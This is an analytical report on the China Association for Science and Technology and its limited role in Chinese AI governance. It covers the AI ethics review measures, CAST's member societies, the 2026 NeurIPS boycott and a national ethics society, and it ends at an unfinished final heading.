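# The influence of the China Association for Science and Technology on Chinese AI governance

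## What CAST is and what would count as influence

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the official umbrella body of China's scientific societies. Its members include the national learned societies for artificial intelligence, computing and automation, and it has branches in provinces, cities and counties. Its stated task is to connect scientists and engineers with the Chinese Communist Party and the government. CAST is also one of eleven bodies behind the draft of China's rules on ethics review for AI projects. Any judgement of how far it has shaped what Chinese AI developers may do, and how they do it, depends on what kind of organisation CAST is and what counts as influence.

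### A people's organization under Party leadership

A 1949 meeting of scientific organisations led to the founding in 1950 of two national bodies, a federation of natural science societies and an association for popularising science. They merged into CAST in September 1958, according to CAST's *About Us*. CAST's *China Association for Science and Technology 2019 Budget* records that the Party's Central Committee approved the merger. The authorities dissolved CAST during the Cultural Revolution, according to Xu's *四十载砥砺前行 新时代再书华章* (2018), and its second national congress did not meet until March 1980.

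In English, CAST calls itself the country's largest "non-governmental organization" of scientific and technological professionals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the budget, describes CAST in a preface as "run by the Communist Party". CAST's charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), is closer to CSET's description. Under Article 1, CAST is a "people's organization" led by the Party. This class of official body also includes the Communist Youth League. Article 4 puts a leading Party group in charge of setting CAST's direction and ensuring that it carries out Party policy. The charter lists state appropriations first among CAST's sources of income, ahead of donations and membership fees.

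CAST's national congress meets every five years. The latest, in July 2026, elected a 348-member National Committee, adopted a plan for the years to 2030 and amended the charter, as Gao reported in *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕* (2026). On July 11 the new committee elected Wang Guangqian as chairman (some official English pages say "president"), and CAST's Standing Committee appointed He Junke first secretary of the Secretariat, according to CPPCC's *Wang Guangqian elected chairman of CAST National Committee* (2026). Wang, a hydraulics scientist, succeeded Wan Gang, who had held the post for a decade, as Caixin noted in *Hydraulics Scientist Tapped to Lead China's Top Science Association* (2026).

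The chairman represents CAST in public, while the Secretariat runs its daily work. CPPCC's *Wang Guangqian attends main forum of 28th CAST annual meeting in Beijing* (2026) lists He Junke, who led the Communist Youth League until 2023, as executive vice-chairman and head of both the Secretariat and the leading Party group. He also sits on the Party's Central Committee, according to the leadership page of CAST's *About Us*.

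According to its profile, CAST has 210 national member societies. The page still names Wan Gang as president, so the figure predates the 2026 congress. CAST also has a seat in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the national advisory body in which political parties and social groups discuss state affairs but do not make law. The seat gives CAST a recognised place to offer advice, and Wang is a vice-chairman of the conference's National Committee.

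Officials usually describe CAST as a "bridge" between the Party and scientists. Under Article 8 of its charter, CAST is supposed to publicise Party policy among scientists and pass their suggestions, opinions and demands upwards. Under Article 13, it is also supposed to organise scientists to take part in the research, consultation and drafting behind science policy and law.

The 2026 congress emphasised leadership from above. Cai Qi, who sits on the Party's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, asked Party committees and governments to strengthen their leadership of CAST's work, and asked CAST to extend its organisation into emerging fields, as Xinhua reported in *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会举行第二次全体会议* (2026). Wang said that CAST's services should follow wherever the Party deploys its central work, as Liu reported in *王光谦当选中国科协第十一届全国委员会主席* (2026). This makes it harder to attribute influence to CAST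 itself. If AI researchers change their habits because CAST urged them to, the Party may have made the decision and used CAST to carry it out.

### How the state supervises the societies

CAST's affiliated societies have a different legal label, "social organization", which in China means something narrower than "civil society group". These organisations are non-profit and citizens join them voluntarily, but they must register with the government, and a Party or government body oversees them. They therefore all have "at least a quasi-official character", according to a CSET translator's note to MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025).

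Under the usual arrangement, "dual management", one office registers an organisation and a second body supervises its work. The guidance to the Beijing Municipal Government's model charter, *北京市社会团体章程示范文本*, also allows for organisations that register directly and have no supervising body, though the model still requires each to set up a Party organisation. CAST itself has acted as a supervising body. In August 2020 a national reform separated seven industry associations from it, including the China Association for Standardization, and they have had no supervising authority since. Control has tightened in Sichuan province, where the registrar, the supervising body and the authority for the relevant sector now jointly check a new organisation's name and scope, according to *2025年社会组织规范管理文件解读* (2025), a briefing from 四川省科协学会服务中心, the service centre for societies under the provincial science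 association.

A national society that wants to join CAST accepts a further layer of control. Under the 2021 charter it needs at least 1,000 individual members, legal registration and a working Party organisation. Once inside, it must:

- accept CAST's leadership and carry out its resolutions
- complete the tasks that CAST entrusts to it
- obtain the approval of CAST's Standing Committee before it leaves.

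CAST can order a badly run society to reform, issue a warning and, for serious violations, revoke its membership. In a review of its work in 2024, CAST (2025) reported warnings and revoked memberships involving nine societies. CAST also reported in its plan for 2021–2025, *中国科协组织建设"十四五"规划*, that Party organisations and Party work already covered all its societies.

Unlike a government department, each society has its own members' congress, which sets its policy, writes its charter and elects its council. A group of AI researchers can therefore start a project through a society without a request from a ministry. But CAST also organises its societies to take on government work, including drafting technical standards. When a society publishes a norm on AI, it may be acting on its own initiative or carrying out a commission, and the document alone often won't show which.

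### The bodies around CAST

Several other organisations have a hand in AI governance, and their names and abbreviations are easy to mix up.

- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) coordinates oversight of research ethics nationwide.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator. It is behind the main binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on AI ethics review under rules issued in 2026.
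- The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is the state's main research organisation. It is separate from CAST, with its own president, Hou Jianguo, and its own ministerial-level Party group, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Leadership* page shows.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state think tank linked to MIIT.

The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party set up in March 2023, ranks above the ministries. It took over strategic planning for science and technology from MOST and coordinates policy across ministries, research institutes and industry. MOST handles its administrative work, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, directs its office. The commission works largely out of public view. The name of its leader, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, became public only in June 2024.

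### Three kinds of document

Chinese AI governance produces texts of very different force, and a contribution to one kind may have no effect on another.

Principles are the weakest. They set out values, such as fairness or human control, without a procedure for applying them or a penalty for ignoring them, so a developer can endorse principles without changing what it does.

Ethics review rules require an organisation to submit certain projects to an ethics committee or an outside service centre, which can approve them, send them back for revision or refuse them. These rules can take principles that were at first only exhortations and turn them into criteria that a project may fail. Article 3 of MIIT's 2025 draft lists eight principles, including human well-being, fairness and accountability, and Article 15 turns several of them into points for reviewers to check, such as whether users can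 intervene in a system's basic operations.

Binding regulations on services apply to products that companies offer to the public. They cover recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. The state's tools include registration, filing and administrative approval, so it can keep a product off the market if the company fails to comply.

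The draft ethics review rules call for a second review of projects on an official high-risk list, by experts whom the authorities convene. Article 26 lets a project skip this review if a service regulation already requires registration, filing or approval and makes ethical compliance a condition of it. For some commercial systems, the decisive check could therefore take place under service regulations, and an organisation with a say only in ethics review would have no part in it.

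### Four tests of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from having a name on a cover page to changing what engineers build. Four tests separate these meanings, and an imaginary rule on AI tutoring software for schoolchildren can illustrate all of them.

CAST has a formal role when it signs a document. In the imaginary case, its name appears ninth in a list of ten issuing bodies. Chinese agencies often co-issue rules, with several bodies signing one text that a lead ministry has usually drafted. A signature shows that CAST had a recognised place in the process, but reveals little about what it did there. Its position in the list can be a clue. CAST comes last of the eleven bodies on the 2025 AI ethics draft. It comes first of eight, ahead of MOST and CAS, on its *2026年全国科学道德和学风建设宣讲教育工作要点* (2026), a notice about teaching research ethics and good academic conduct, which also gives CAST's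 provincial branches the lead in their areas. CAST's standing varies with the subject, and education in research conduct is nearer to its core work than the regulation of AI.

CAST has assigned power if the text of a rule lets it make decisions or impose penalties. For example, if an article of the tutoring rule allowed CAST to suspend any ethics committee that approved unsafe software, CAST would have authority over people outside its own membership. CAST can already expel a member society, but that power affects AI companies only indirectly, if at all.

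One test of influence, traceable text, is whether a provision goes back to a CAST proposal. Suppose the computing society had proposed in March that teachers must be able to overrule any grade the software gives, and the ministry's September draft contained the same requirement in nearly the same words. That would be good evidence of influence but not proof, because both might have copied a foreign guideline or an earlier ministry paper. The more unusual the shared wording, the less likely a common source is. A shared commitment to "fairness" would not be evidence, because nearly every AI policy document includes one.

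Changed conduct means that developers or researchers act differently. In the tutoring case, companies might add a button for overruling grades after the society publishes its norm but before any ministry requires the button. If they added it only after a binding regulation took effect, the threat of a penalty would be a simpler explanation than the norm.

CAST could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. A society may sign a rule it had no part in writing, or draft an important passage of one that only other bodies sign. Conduct can also change without a rule, if enough researchers come to regard a practice as disreputable.

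### What public sources leave out

Much policy advice in China goes through internal reports and closed meetings. CAST is open about giving advice but much less open about its content. In its review of 2024, it reported that its societies had put forward 10,138 "high-quality consulting suggestions", but it described none of them. Before the 2026 congress, CAST published an essay on its social media channel, *同心奋斗，向着科技强国阔步前行* (Zhong 2026), that credits it with research findings that became policy measures over the previous five years, without naming any. Some of the suggestions may have dealt with AI, but an outsider cannot tell how many did, who read them or whether any official acted on them.

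The absence of a public record is therefore weak evidence that CAST had no influence. The strength of this evidence depends on how often successful advice leaves a trace. As a made-up example, suppose that outsiders can trace one in five pieces of adopted advice, and that unadopted advice never looks adopted. Someone who first thought there was a 50% chance that CAST's advice changed a particular rule should lower that to about 44% (0.8 divided by 1.8) after finding no trace. If outsiders could trace four in five, the chance would fall to about 17%.

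The true rate is unknown. It is probably low for advice to top leaders and higher for society standards and open consultations, where drafts and authors are easier to find. CAST also has a reason to advertise its successes to the Party that leads it and the scientists it represents, so the lack of a named example in its publicity is somewhat stronger evidence against influence than the same lack would be for a ministry. A claim of influence needs its own evidence, because the possibility that CAST gave advice through closed channels is no reason to think that it did, or that anyone followed the advice.

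Secrecy hampers the search for traceable text more than the other three tests, because an influential proposal may never have been made public. Formal role is easy to check, because issuing bodies put their names on the rules they release. Assigned power is nearly as easy to check. AI developers would need to know if a published rule let CAST approve, inspect or punish them, so if the text gives CAST no such power, CAST almost certainly has none under that rule.

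## CAST's part in the AI ethics review rules

CAST has co-issued one set of rules that bears on AI, the rules on ethics review. They grew out of a 2022 policy document. CAST co-issued a general procedure for all the sciences in 2023 and a version written for AI in 2026. The articles of these two documents show how much CAST and its societies have gained from co-issuing them.

### The Opinions of 2022

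In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published *关于加强科技伦理治理的意见*, the "Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics". The document set policy for ministries and local governments to turn into detailed rules. It assigned a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee to guide and coordinate the system, with the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) as its secretariat. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies became responsible for their own projects, and they must set up a review committee if their AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

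The Opinions do not mention CAST by name. One paragraph deals with science and technology "social organizations", which include both CAST's affiliated societies and others. These organizations are supposed to involve researchers in ethics governance, promote self-discipline in their industries, cooperate with universities and companies, and teach the public about ethics. Other passages encourage them to study ethical theory and help spot new risks early. The paragraph also calls for a national society for science and technology ethics. That society was founded only on 27 November 2026, with CAST as its supervising body (Wen and Fan 2026, *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*).

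A society can urge its members to behave ethically, but the Opinions give it no say in the penalties for those who don't. The institution where a violation took place investigates first, and the authorities above it step in if its leaders are suspected. Regulators, funders and employers can stop a project, recover its funding or temporarily bar a researcher from publicly funded work.

### From MOST's rules to MIIT's

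MOST and nine other bodies turned the Opinions into a working procedure with *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), trial measures for ethics review in every field of science. The measures are dated 7 September 2023 and were published on 8 October, according to MOST's web page. CAST is listed ninth of the ten issuers, ahead only of the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission. According to the covering notice, the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to the text.

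The AI version followed in August 2025 as a draft for public comment, which listed MIIT first among the eleven issuing bodies and the CAC second. MIIT and its partners finalised it on 20 March 2026 as *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), here called the AI Measures, and it became public in early April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that ten departments issued it. The education ministry had joined since the draft, and the culture and tourism ministry and the National Financial Regulatory Administration were no longer included.

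| Text | Listed first | CAST's place | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Measures | MOST | 9th of 10 | MOST |
| 2025 AI draft | MIIT | 11th of 11 | MIIT with other departments |
| 2026 AI Measures | MIIT | 10th of 10 | MIIT with other departments |

CAST's low place in both AI lists proves little. The lists start with MIIT and end with CAS and CAST, after the ministries and regulators, which looks like ordinary protocol. The order can also be a poor clue to influence. The CAC dropped from second to eighth in the issuing notice reproduced in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), yet Article 26, which lets filing systems like the CAC's replace part of the ethics procedure, barely changed.

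### What the AI Measures offer societies

The AI Measures mention societies in five articles, mostly in a chapter on "services and promotion". Article 4 encourages them to help write, test and spread ethics standards. Article 6 encourages research on ethics review, Article 7 gives them a role in public education, and Article 8 provides for training support. All of these articles except Article 7 also cover universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies.

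The value of the invitation in Article 4 depends partly on who runs the standards work. MIIT's plan for its own AI standards committee, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, includes ethics in the committee's remit and places the secretariat at CAICT, a think tank close to MIIT. The committee may invite experts from associations and other bodies, so a society could get a seat, but MIIT set up the committee and CAICT administers it.

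Article 34 goes a little further and lets societies write specific norms and guidelines on AI ethics review and services for their own fields. No article requires review committees to follow them, though an inexperienced committee might well find a ready-made checklist useful. The permission predates 2026, since Article 53 of the 2023 Measures gives it in nearly the same words.

The ministries make the decisions. MIIT and MOST, with other departments, draw up the list of high-risk activities that need expert re-examination (Article 21). MOST coordinates ethics supervision nationwide, while MIIT and other departments are responsible for AI (Article 29). MIIT, with other departments, interprets the rules (Article 36). "Other departments" might sometimes include CAST, but these articles don't guarantee it a role.

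Much of the procedure falls to "relevant competent departments", which Article 33 defines as departments under the State Council, and to authorities that each province designates. CAST is a people's organization, not a State Council department, and its provincial branches are unlikely to be designated as provincial authorities.

Public comment did little to change the societies' role and gave them no decision-making power. MIIT's 2025 draft encouraged them to pursue "cutting-edge technological innovation and cross-disciplinary research" in AI ethics, while the final Article 6 refers more narrowly to research on ethics review. Article 7 of the draft referred to societies concerned with science and technology ethics, and the final version refers to science and technology societies in general. Article 34 now covers guidelines on ethics services as well as on review. Some of these differences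 may come from the English translation of the draft.

Other parts of the draft changed more. The draft already let authorities entrust re-examinations to service centres, but the final text forbids a centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project. The final text also names the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as grounds for punishing violations, whereas the draft named only the law on scientific and technological progress.

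### An algorithm that can sway public opinion

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou is developing a model that chooses which news stories millions of people see on their phones. The model would fall under the second of three entries on the high-risk list, which covers algorithms, applications and systems able to influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the list in full.

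The project leader first applies to the company's own ethics committee. The application describes the algorithm, its data sources and its intended users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the review meeting, and between them they must have expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They check, for instance, whether the training data were chosen sensibly and whether users can intervene in the system's basic operation. The committee has 30 days after accepting the application to approve the project, send it back for revision or refuse it, but can take longer if the case is complicated.

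If the company's committee approves, the company applies to the provincial authority in Zhejiang for expert re-examination. (A centrally owned state enterprise would apply to a ministry instead.) Under the 2023 Measures, the authority convenes a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the company's committee. The panel examines whether the committee followed the rules and weighed the risks reasonably, and two-thirds of the panel's members must support its opinion. If the authority receives the application on 1 April, it must answer by 1 May.

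The company's committee makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. If it approves the project on 5 May, the company has 30 days to register the project on a national platform that MOST runs. The committee should generally carry out a follow-up review within six months, by early November, and can suspend or end the project if the risks have grown. If the risks change in a major way, the project goes through both reviews again.

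None of these steps requires anyone to get CAST's agreement or even inform it. A professor who belongs to the national AI society could sit on the panel, but the provincial authority would have chosen the professor as an individual expert. The committee could also use a society's guideline as a checklist. Such influence might matter a good deal in practice, but it would depend on the guideline's quality and the committee's willingness to use it.

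### When a filing replaces the second review

The expert panel might not have to re-examine the company's project. Article 26 waives re-examination for projects whose registration, filing or approval under the service regulations already includes an ethics check. A model that selects news for the public is a likely candidate for this exemption, because providers of certain algorithms already have to file with the CAC. The exemption covers only the re-examination, so the company's own committee would still have to review the project.

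In an official explanation of the rules, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), MIIT's science and technology department said the exemption was meant to reduce the burden of compliance on companies. Article 34 of the 2023 Measures already contained a similar exemption, but it also required the regulators and the organisation doing the work to strictly carry out their ethical responsibilities. Article 26 omits this requirement and does not settle who decides whether a filing system checks ethics thoroughly enough.

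Geopolitechs describes a "dual-track" system in which companies submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. The AI Measures contain no such requirement, so it would have to come from the filing rules. If regulators ask for this proof, a company's ethics committee matters even where no expert panel meets, because its approval becomes part of the filing.

Because of the exemption, expert re-examination applies to fewer projects, mainly high-risk research and systems that no regulation of public-facing services covers. University laboratories would do some of this work. They are closer to CAST's usual constituency than a company with a news app is, but CAST has no more say over their projects than over the company's.

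### The 2026 pilot

MIIT began testing the system soon after issuing the rules. On 9 May 2026, its general office announced a pilot in provinces that have national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Each province was to nominate one or two cities, and the pilot was to run from 1 June to 30 November, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026).

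The cities' tasks included setting up committees and service centres, reviewing real projects and turning what they learned into technical standards. Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert re-examinations. That is a low target for six months, which suggests MIIT wanted to test the procedure before many projects went through it. The results were also meant to help revise the high-risk list. MIIT checked progress every month, and the *Beijing News* (2026) reported on 26 August that the ministry was organising reviews and services in several cities.

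A CAST body is most likely to gain power over individual projects by hosting a service centre. Article 11 allows provincial authorities and ministries to set up a centre at a suitable organisation, and a learned society with enough full-time staff could qualify. The society could then refuse a company's project or conduct a re-examination on the government's behalf. Its power would come from the authority that chose it, which would also supervise its work.

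It is unclear whether any CAST body runs such a centre. SESEC and Xinhua describe no role for CAST in the pilot, but they do not name the centres' hosts either, so a local society may be running one.

### Who wrote the rules

No official document in this series identifies who wrote a particular article, but several details suggest that the lead ministries did the drafting. MIIT published the AI draft on its own website, and the final version carries an MIIT document number. MIIT's science and technology department signed the official explanation alone, not on behalf of the other issuers. The 2023 Measures also carry a MOST document number, and MOST kept the right to interpret them.

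Much of the AI text also comes from the 2023 Measures, which the MIIT department calls its foundation. The three entries on the AI high-risk list repeat word for word the last three of the seven entries on the 2023 list. The 2023 Measures also included the 30-day limit for re-examination and the six-month interval for follow-up. CAST signed those Measures too, so it could have contributed to these provisions in 2023, but a search for its influence on them has to start before MIIT took over.

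The newer material is a more promising place to look for CAST's influence. Under Article 15, reviewers are to consider "algorithmic exploitation", the quality of a system's logs and its behaviour under extreme conditions. The computing and AI societies have obvious expertise on these points, but that alone is not good evidence of influence, because MIIT could get the same advice from CAICT and company engineers. A society paper from before August 2025 that used the same unusual wording would be good evidence that the drafters had borrowed from it.

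### What the signature is worth

The best reason to take CAST's signature seriously is its network. The 2026 notice is addressed to local science and technology associations, among other bodies, while the 2023 notice referred only to "relevant" departments and organisations. CAST's member bodies have to carry out its decisions. Under its membership rules, *中国科学技术协会团体会员管理办法* (2023), they can include associations inside universities, hospitals and companies as well as the national societies. By signing, CAST committed itself to rules that it can pass down to all of them. On a generous reading, Article 29 also supports this view, because it has each department supervise ethics review in "its own system", and CAST, as one of the "ten departments", has a system of its own.

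This gives CAST a real part in spreading the rules but adds little to their force. Article 9 requires a company to set up an ethics committee whether or not it has a CAST association on the premises. The AI Measures' requests to societies are voluntary, so CAST would have to issue a further instruction before any society had to write a guideline or train reviewers. The generous reading of Article 29 would at most let CAST oversee AI projects within its own organisation, where few consequential AI systems are built.

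As a signatory, CAST may also have had a chance to request changes before the text was final, and it may have asked for a larger role for societies. Societies appear more often in the AI Measures than in the 2023 Measures, which mention them only once. But the 2022 Opinions had already called on societies to work on research and public education, so MIIT's drafters could have taken these tasks from there without prompting from CAST.

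CAST's bargaining power would also have been limited. The culture and tourism ministry and the financial regulator were named on the draft but not on the final text, and MIIT issued the rules anyway. It is unclear whether the two withdrew or MIIT left them out. Either way, MIIT could issue the rules without every body named on the draft, so a threat by CAST to withhold its signature would probably have had little effect.

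## What CAST's societies have done on AI ethics

CAST's societies can write guidelines, publish standards and tell their members which conferences to avoid without a ministry's agreement. Their most forceful action, a boycott of an AI conference in March 2026, concerned where Chinese scientists publish. Their work on how companies should build and use AI has moved more slowly, and companies don't have to follow it.

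### The AI association's guidelines

In 2018 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the national society for the field, appointed Chen Xiaoping to set up an ethics committee and draft guidelines, according to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019). Chen was a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, where his laboratory had built KeJia, a prize-winning service robot, according to Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019). He was concerned about machines that act on their own. Humanoid robots might one day join people's daily lives, but their risks were uncertain. Chen expected the guidelines to take "quite a while", according to Shine's *Committee to prepare draft ethics guide*.

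It is unclear whether the committee ever finished them. In September 2021 a state body, the National New Generation AI Governance Professional Committee, issued national ethical norms. They contain six basic requirements, such as protecting privacy and keeping AI controllable, and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. These norms are weak too. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation, notes that they include no means of enforcement and no punishments.

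CAAI members may have helped with the 2021 norms. The state committee consulted others before finishing the text, according to MOST's notice, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). But the norms' opening paragraph says they are meant to implement two earlier policy texts, the national AI development plan and a set of governance principles, so much of the content more likely came from those.

### Group standards

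A society can also publish a "group standard", a voluntary standard that an association writes for its members or the public to adopt. The *上海市人工智能行业协会团体标准管理办法（试行）* of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, which is not a CAST society, requires the association's group standards to comply with the law and with mandatory national standards. Once a standard is mature, the association encourages the drafters to apply to turn it into a national or industry standard.

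This gives societies a plausible route to influence. Suppose a society publishes a test of whether users can easily stop an AI agent mid-task. A few companies try it, the society fixes the parts that don't work, and a national standards committee then adopts it. The society's test and the national standard would both be public, so an outsider could compare them line by line.

A group standard proves little on its own because it is easy to issue. In June 2025 a youth innovation and entrepreneurship association in Conghua, a district of Guangzhou, published *生成式人工智能的道德设计规范* (2025), a standard on the ethical design of generative AI. Its drafters came from four colleges and universities and a technology company in Hangzhou. The standard covers developers of every kind of generative AI, from design to use, but it is voluntary, so a large AI company could ignore it without breaking any rule. A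 CAST society has more prestige than a district youth association, but its group standards are also voluntary, so the useful evidence is whether companies or regulators adopt them.

### The boycott of NeurIPS

The societies have more leverage over researchers. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the leading meetings in machine learning. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A foundation in San Diego runs the conference, so US sanctions law applies to it even when it meets abroad, as in December 2026, when the main venue is Sydney.

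On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions. It linked to a US government search tool that covers far more organisations than the conference had to exclude, including Chinese AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk.

The China Computer Federation (CCF) reacted before CAST withdrew its support. By 26 March, the CCF was urging researchers to disengage from NeurIPS unless the organisers changed the rule, and senior researchers were resigning from their roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reported that the Chinese Association of Automation joined the CCF in asking members not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work with it.

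CAST condemned the organisers for bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, reported on 27 March. In CAST's *Statement* (2026), issued the same day, it announced two measures:

- CAST would no longer accept applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. The money would go to domestic conferences, or to international ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights.
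- Papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 would no longer count as "representative achievements", the work an applicant puts forward as their best, in applications for CAST-funded projects.

As an exception, CAST would still recognise a paper's academic influence if the relevant national society had evaluated the paper fairly. This gave the societies a small gatekeeping role, though CAST did not explain how they would evaluate papers.

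The organisers also apologised on 27 March. They explained on the conference's home page, NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), that they had linked to the wrong tool because of a miscommunication with their lawyers. They replaced the link and welcomed submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals". The conference still has to obey US sanctions law, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* noted.

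CAST's two measures probably did little to cause this reversal, because they came on the day of the apology and others had protested earlier. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a sanctioned institution, refused on 26 March to review papers for the conference. The CCF's call also came while the original rule was still in place, so it is more likely than CAST's measures to have added to the pressure.

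### What the boycott did to researchers

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. In April, one researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that deciding whether to submit a paper was "rather difficult". Another scientist, who had helped oversee paper reviews for NeurIPS, said many colleagues would stay away because they feared a submission would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

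If these accounts are right, the boycott changed what some AI researchers did, which the societies' ethics texts have not been shown to do. But two anonymous interviews are not enough to establish how many people the boycott affected or how much of the effect was due to CAST.

CAST's formal penalties were narrow. Suppose a doctoral student in Beijing has a paper accepted at a conference in Sydney. Under the statement, the student cannot get CAST travel money or use the paper as a representative achievement in an application for a CAST-funded project. But the statement does not stop the student's university from counting the paper towards a degree, or another funder from paying for the flight. If the student stays home anyway, the more likely reason is fear that the university or other officials will follow CAST's lead. In that case, CAST's influence comes mostly from signalling what the authorities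 disapprove of, and much of it depends on the Party's authority over CAST.

The boycott was not total. NeurIPS still lists Yisen Wang of Peking University as a tutorial chair, and Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. Liu is the first scholar employed at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). A count of Chinese submissions in 2025 and 2026 would measure the boycott much better than a few prominent names.

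The CCF grades conferences, and Chinese universities use its grades in promotions and performance reviews. The CCF recently lowered the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from A to B. Researchers in China still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting, over 60% of all submissions, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. The article concludes that people may have overestimated the CCF's influence on where researchers submit.

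That conclusion may go too far. The total might have been higher without the downgrade, and some authors may have submitted before hearing of it. Submitting to a downgraded conference also carries less political risk than defying a boycott. Still, the figures suggest that Chinese researchers don't simply follow a society's ranking when a conference suits their work.

CAST also appears to have used the dispute to promote Chinese alternatives to NeurIPS. A scientist involved in one domestic AI conference told The Wire China that national scientific bodies, including CAST, had approached the organisers of such conferences to discuss how to make them more competitive. If researchers move to those conferences, Chinese societies could gain more say over which work earns prestige, perhaps including work on AI safety and ethics, but they would gain no direct control over companies' products.

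### Sixteen societies on global AI governance

On 13 April 2026, about two weeks after the boycott began, 16 CAST societies issued a joint initiative on global AI governance. They included societies for AI, automation, electronics and computer science, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* reported that the China Science and Technology Policy Research Association organised the initiative.

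The societies made human well-being the guiding principle of AI research and security its minimum requirement. They called for all countries to take part equally in research and governance, and for scientists to help the public understand AI's capabilities and risks. They also opposed "technological hegemony", academic barriers, exclusive "small circles" and unreasonable monopolies. Xinhua linked the initiative to the boycott, and CAST had used similar language about hegemony in March.

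Neither report describes any duty for companies, any deadline or any body to carry the initiative out, so it is hard to say what complying with it would involve. It has had no apparent effect on a rule or a product so far. China's foreign ministry had already published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and an action plan in July 2025, so the societies were joining an existing government campaign.

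The comments accompanying the text were more specific. CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* reports that Cui Yong, a professor at Tsinghua University, asked who is responsible when an AI agent makes a decision, and also raised criminals' use of agents and data leaks between connected agents. Cui also co-chairs a working group in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Experts like Cui could influence international standards whether or not anyone acts on the initiative, but that influence would come from their own positions and expertise.

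### The CAST–Fudan institute

In November 2022 CAST and Fudan University in Shanghai opened the CAST-Fudan Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future. The institute has eight full-time researchers and five postdoctoral fellows, according to its own profile. It supports a master's programme in applied ethics and has published a handbook on ethics in AI-assisted medical imaging.

According to one sentence in the profile, MOST "formally accepted" the institute's guidelines on AI in medical research and clinical practice. This may be the best lead on an official use of CAST-backed work. The ministry may have adopted the guidelines as policy. But it also funds some of the institute's research, so officials may simply have accepted a finished piece of work. A later ministry rule with the same distinctive provisions would be evidence that the ministry adopted them.

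The institute has also helped develop Yijian ("Mirror"), an AI agent that assists with ethics reviews. Fudan and its affiliated Zhongshan Hospital have piloted it. Such a tool could affect reviewers' decisions more directly than another list of principles, for example by flagging a missing consent form before a committee meets. According to the profile, ethics experts consider it reliable, but the profile includes no test results.

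### A national ethics society without enforcement powers

The China Science and Technology Ethics Society took much longer to set up. It opened at Fudan in November 2026, four years and eight months after the 2022 Opinions called for it. In November 2025, its organisers held a forum on AI ethics at Fudan under the society's name, marked "in preparation". Wang Jinzhan, a member of CAST's leading Party group, gave the opening speech and called for the society to be set up faster, according to Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025). The reasons for the delay are unclear.

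CAST supervises the national science and technology ethics society, and Fudan University hosts its secretariat. Its first president is Mei Hong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wen and Fan reported that, under its charter, the society is supposed to develop science and technology ethics as a discipline, strengthen ethical norms and serve the national system of ethics governance. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) reports that Mei also listed professional advice, training and international exchange among its tasks.

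None of these tasks involves approving an AI project, inspecting a company or punishing a violation. The society can write a standard, but another body would have to make it compulsory. The society is only days old, so its lack of standards so far is no evidence of how useful it will be.

### The case for acting before the law

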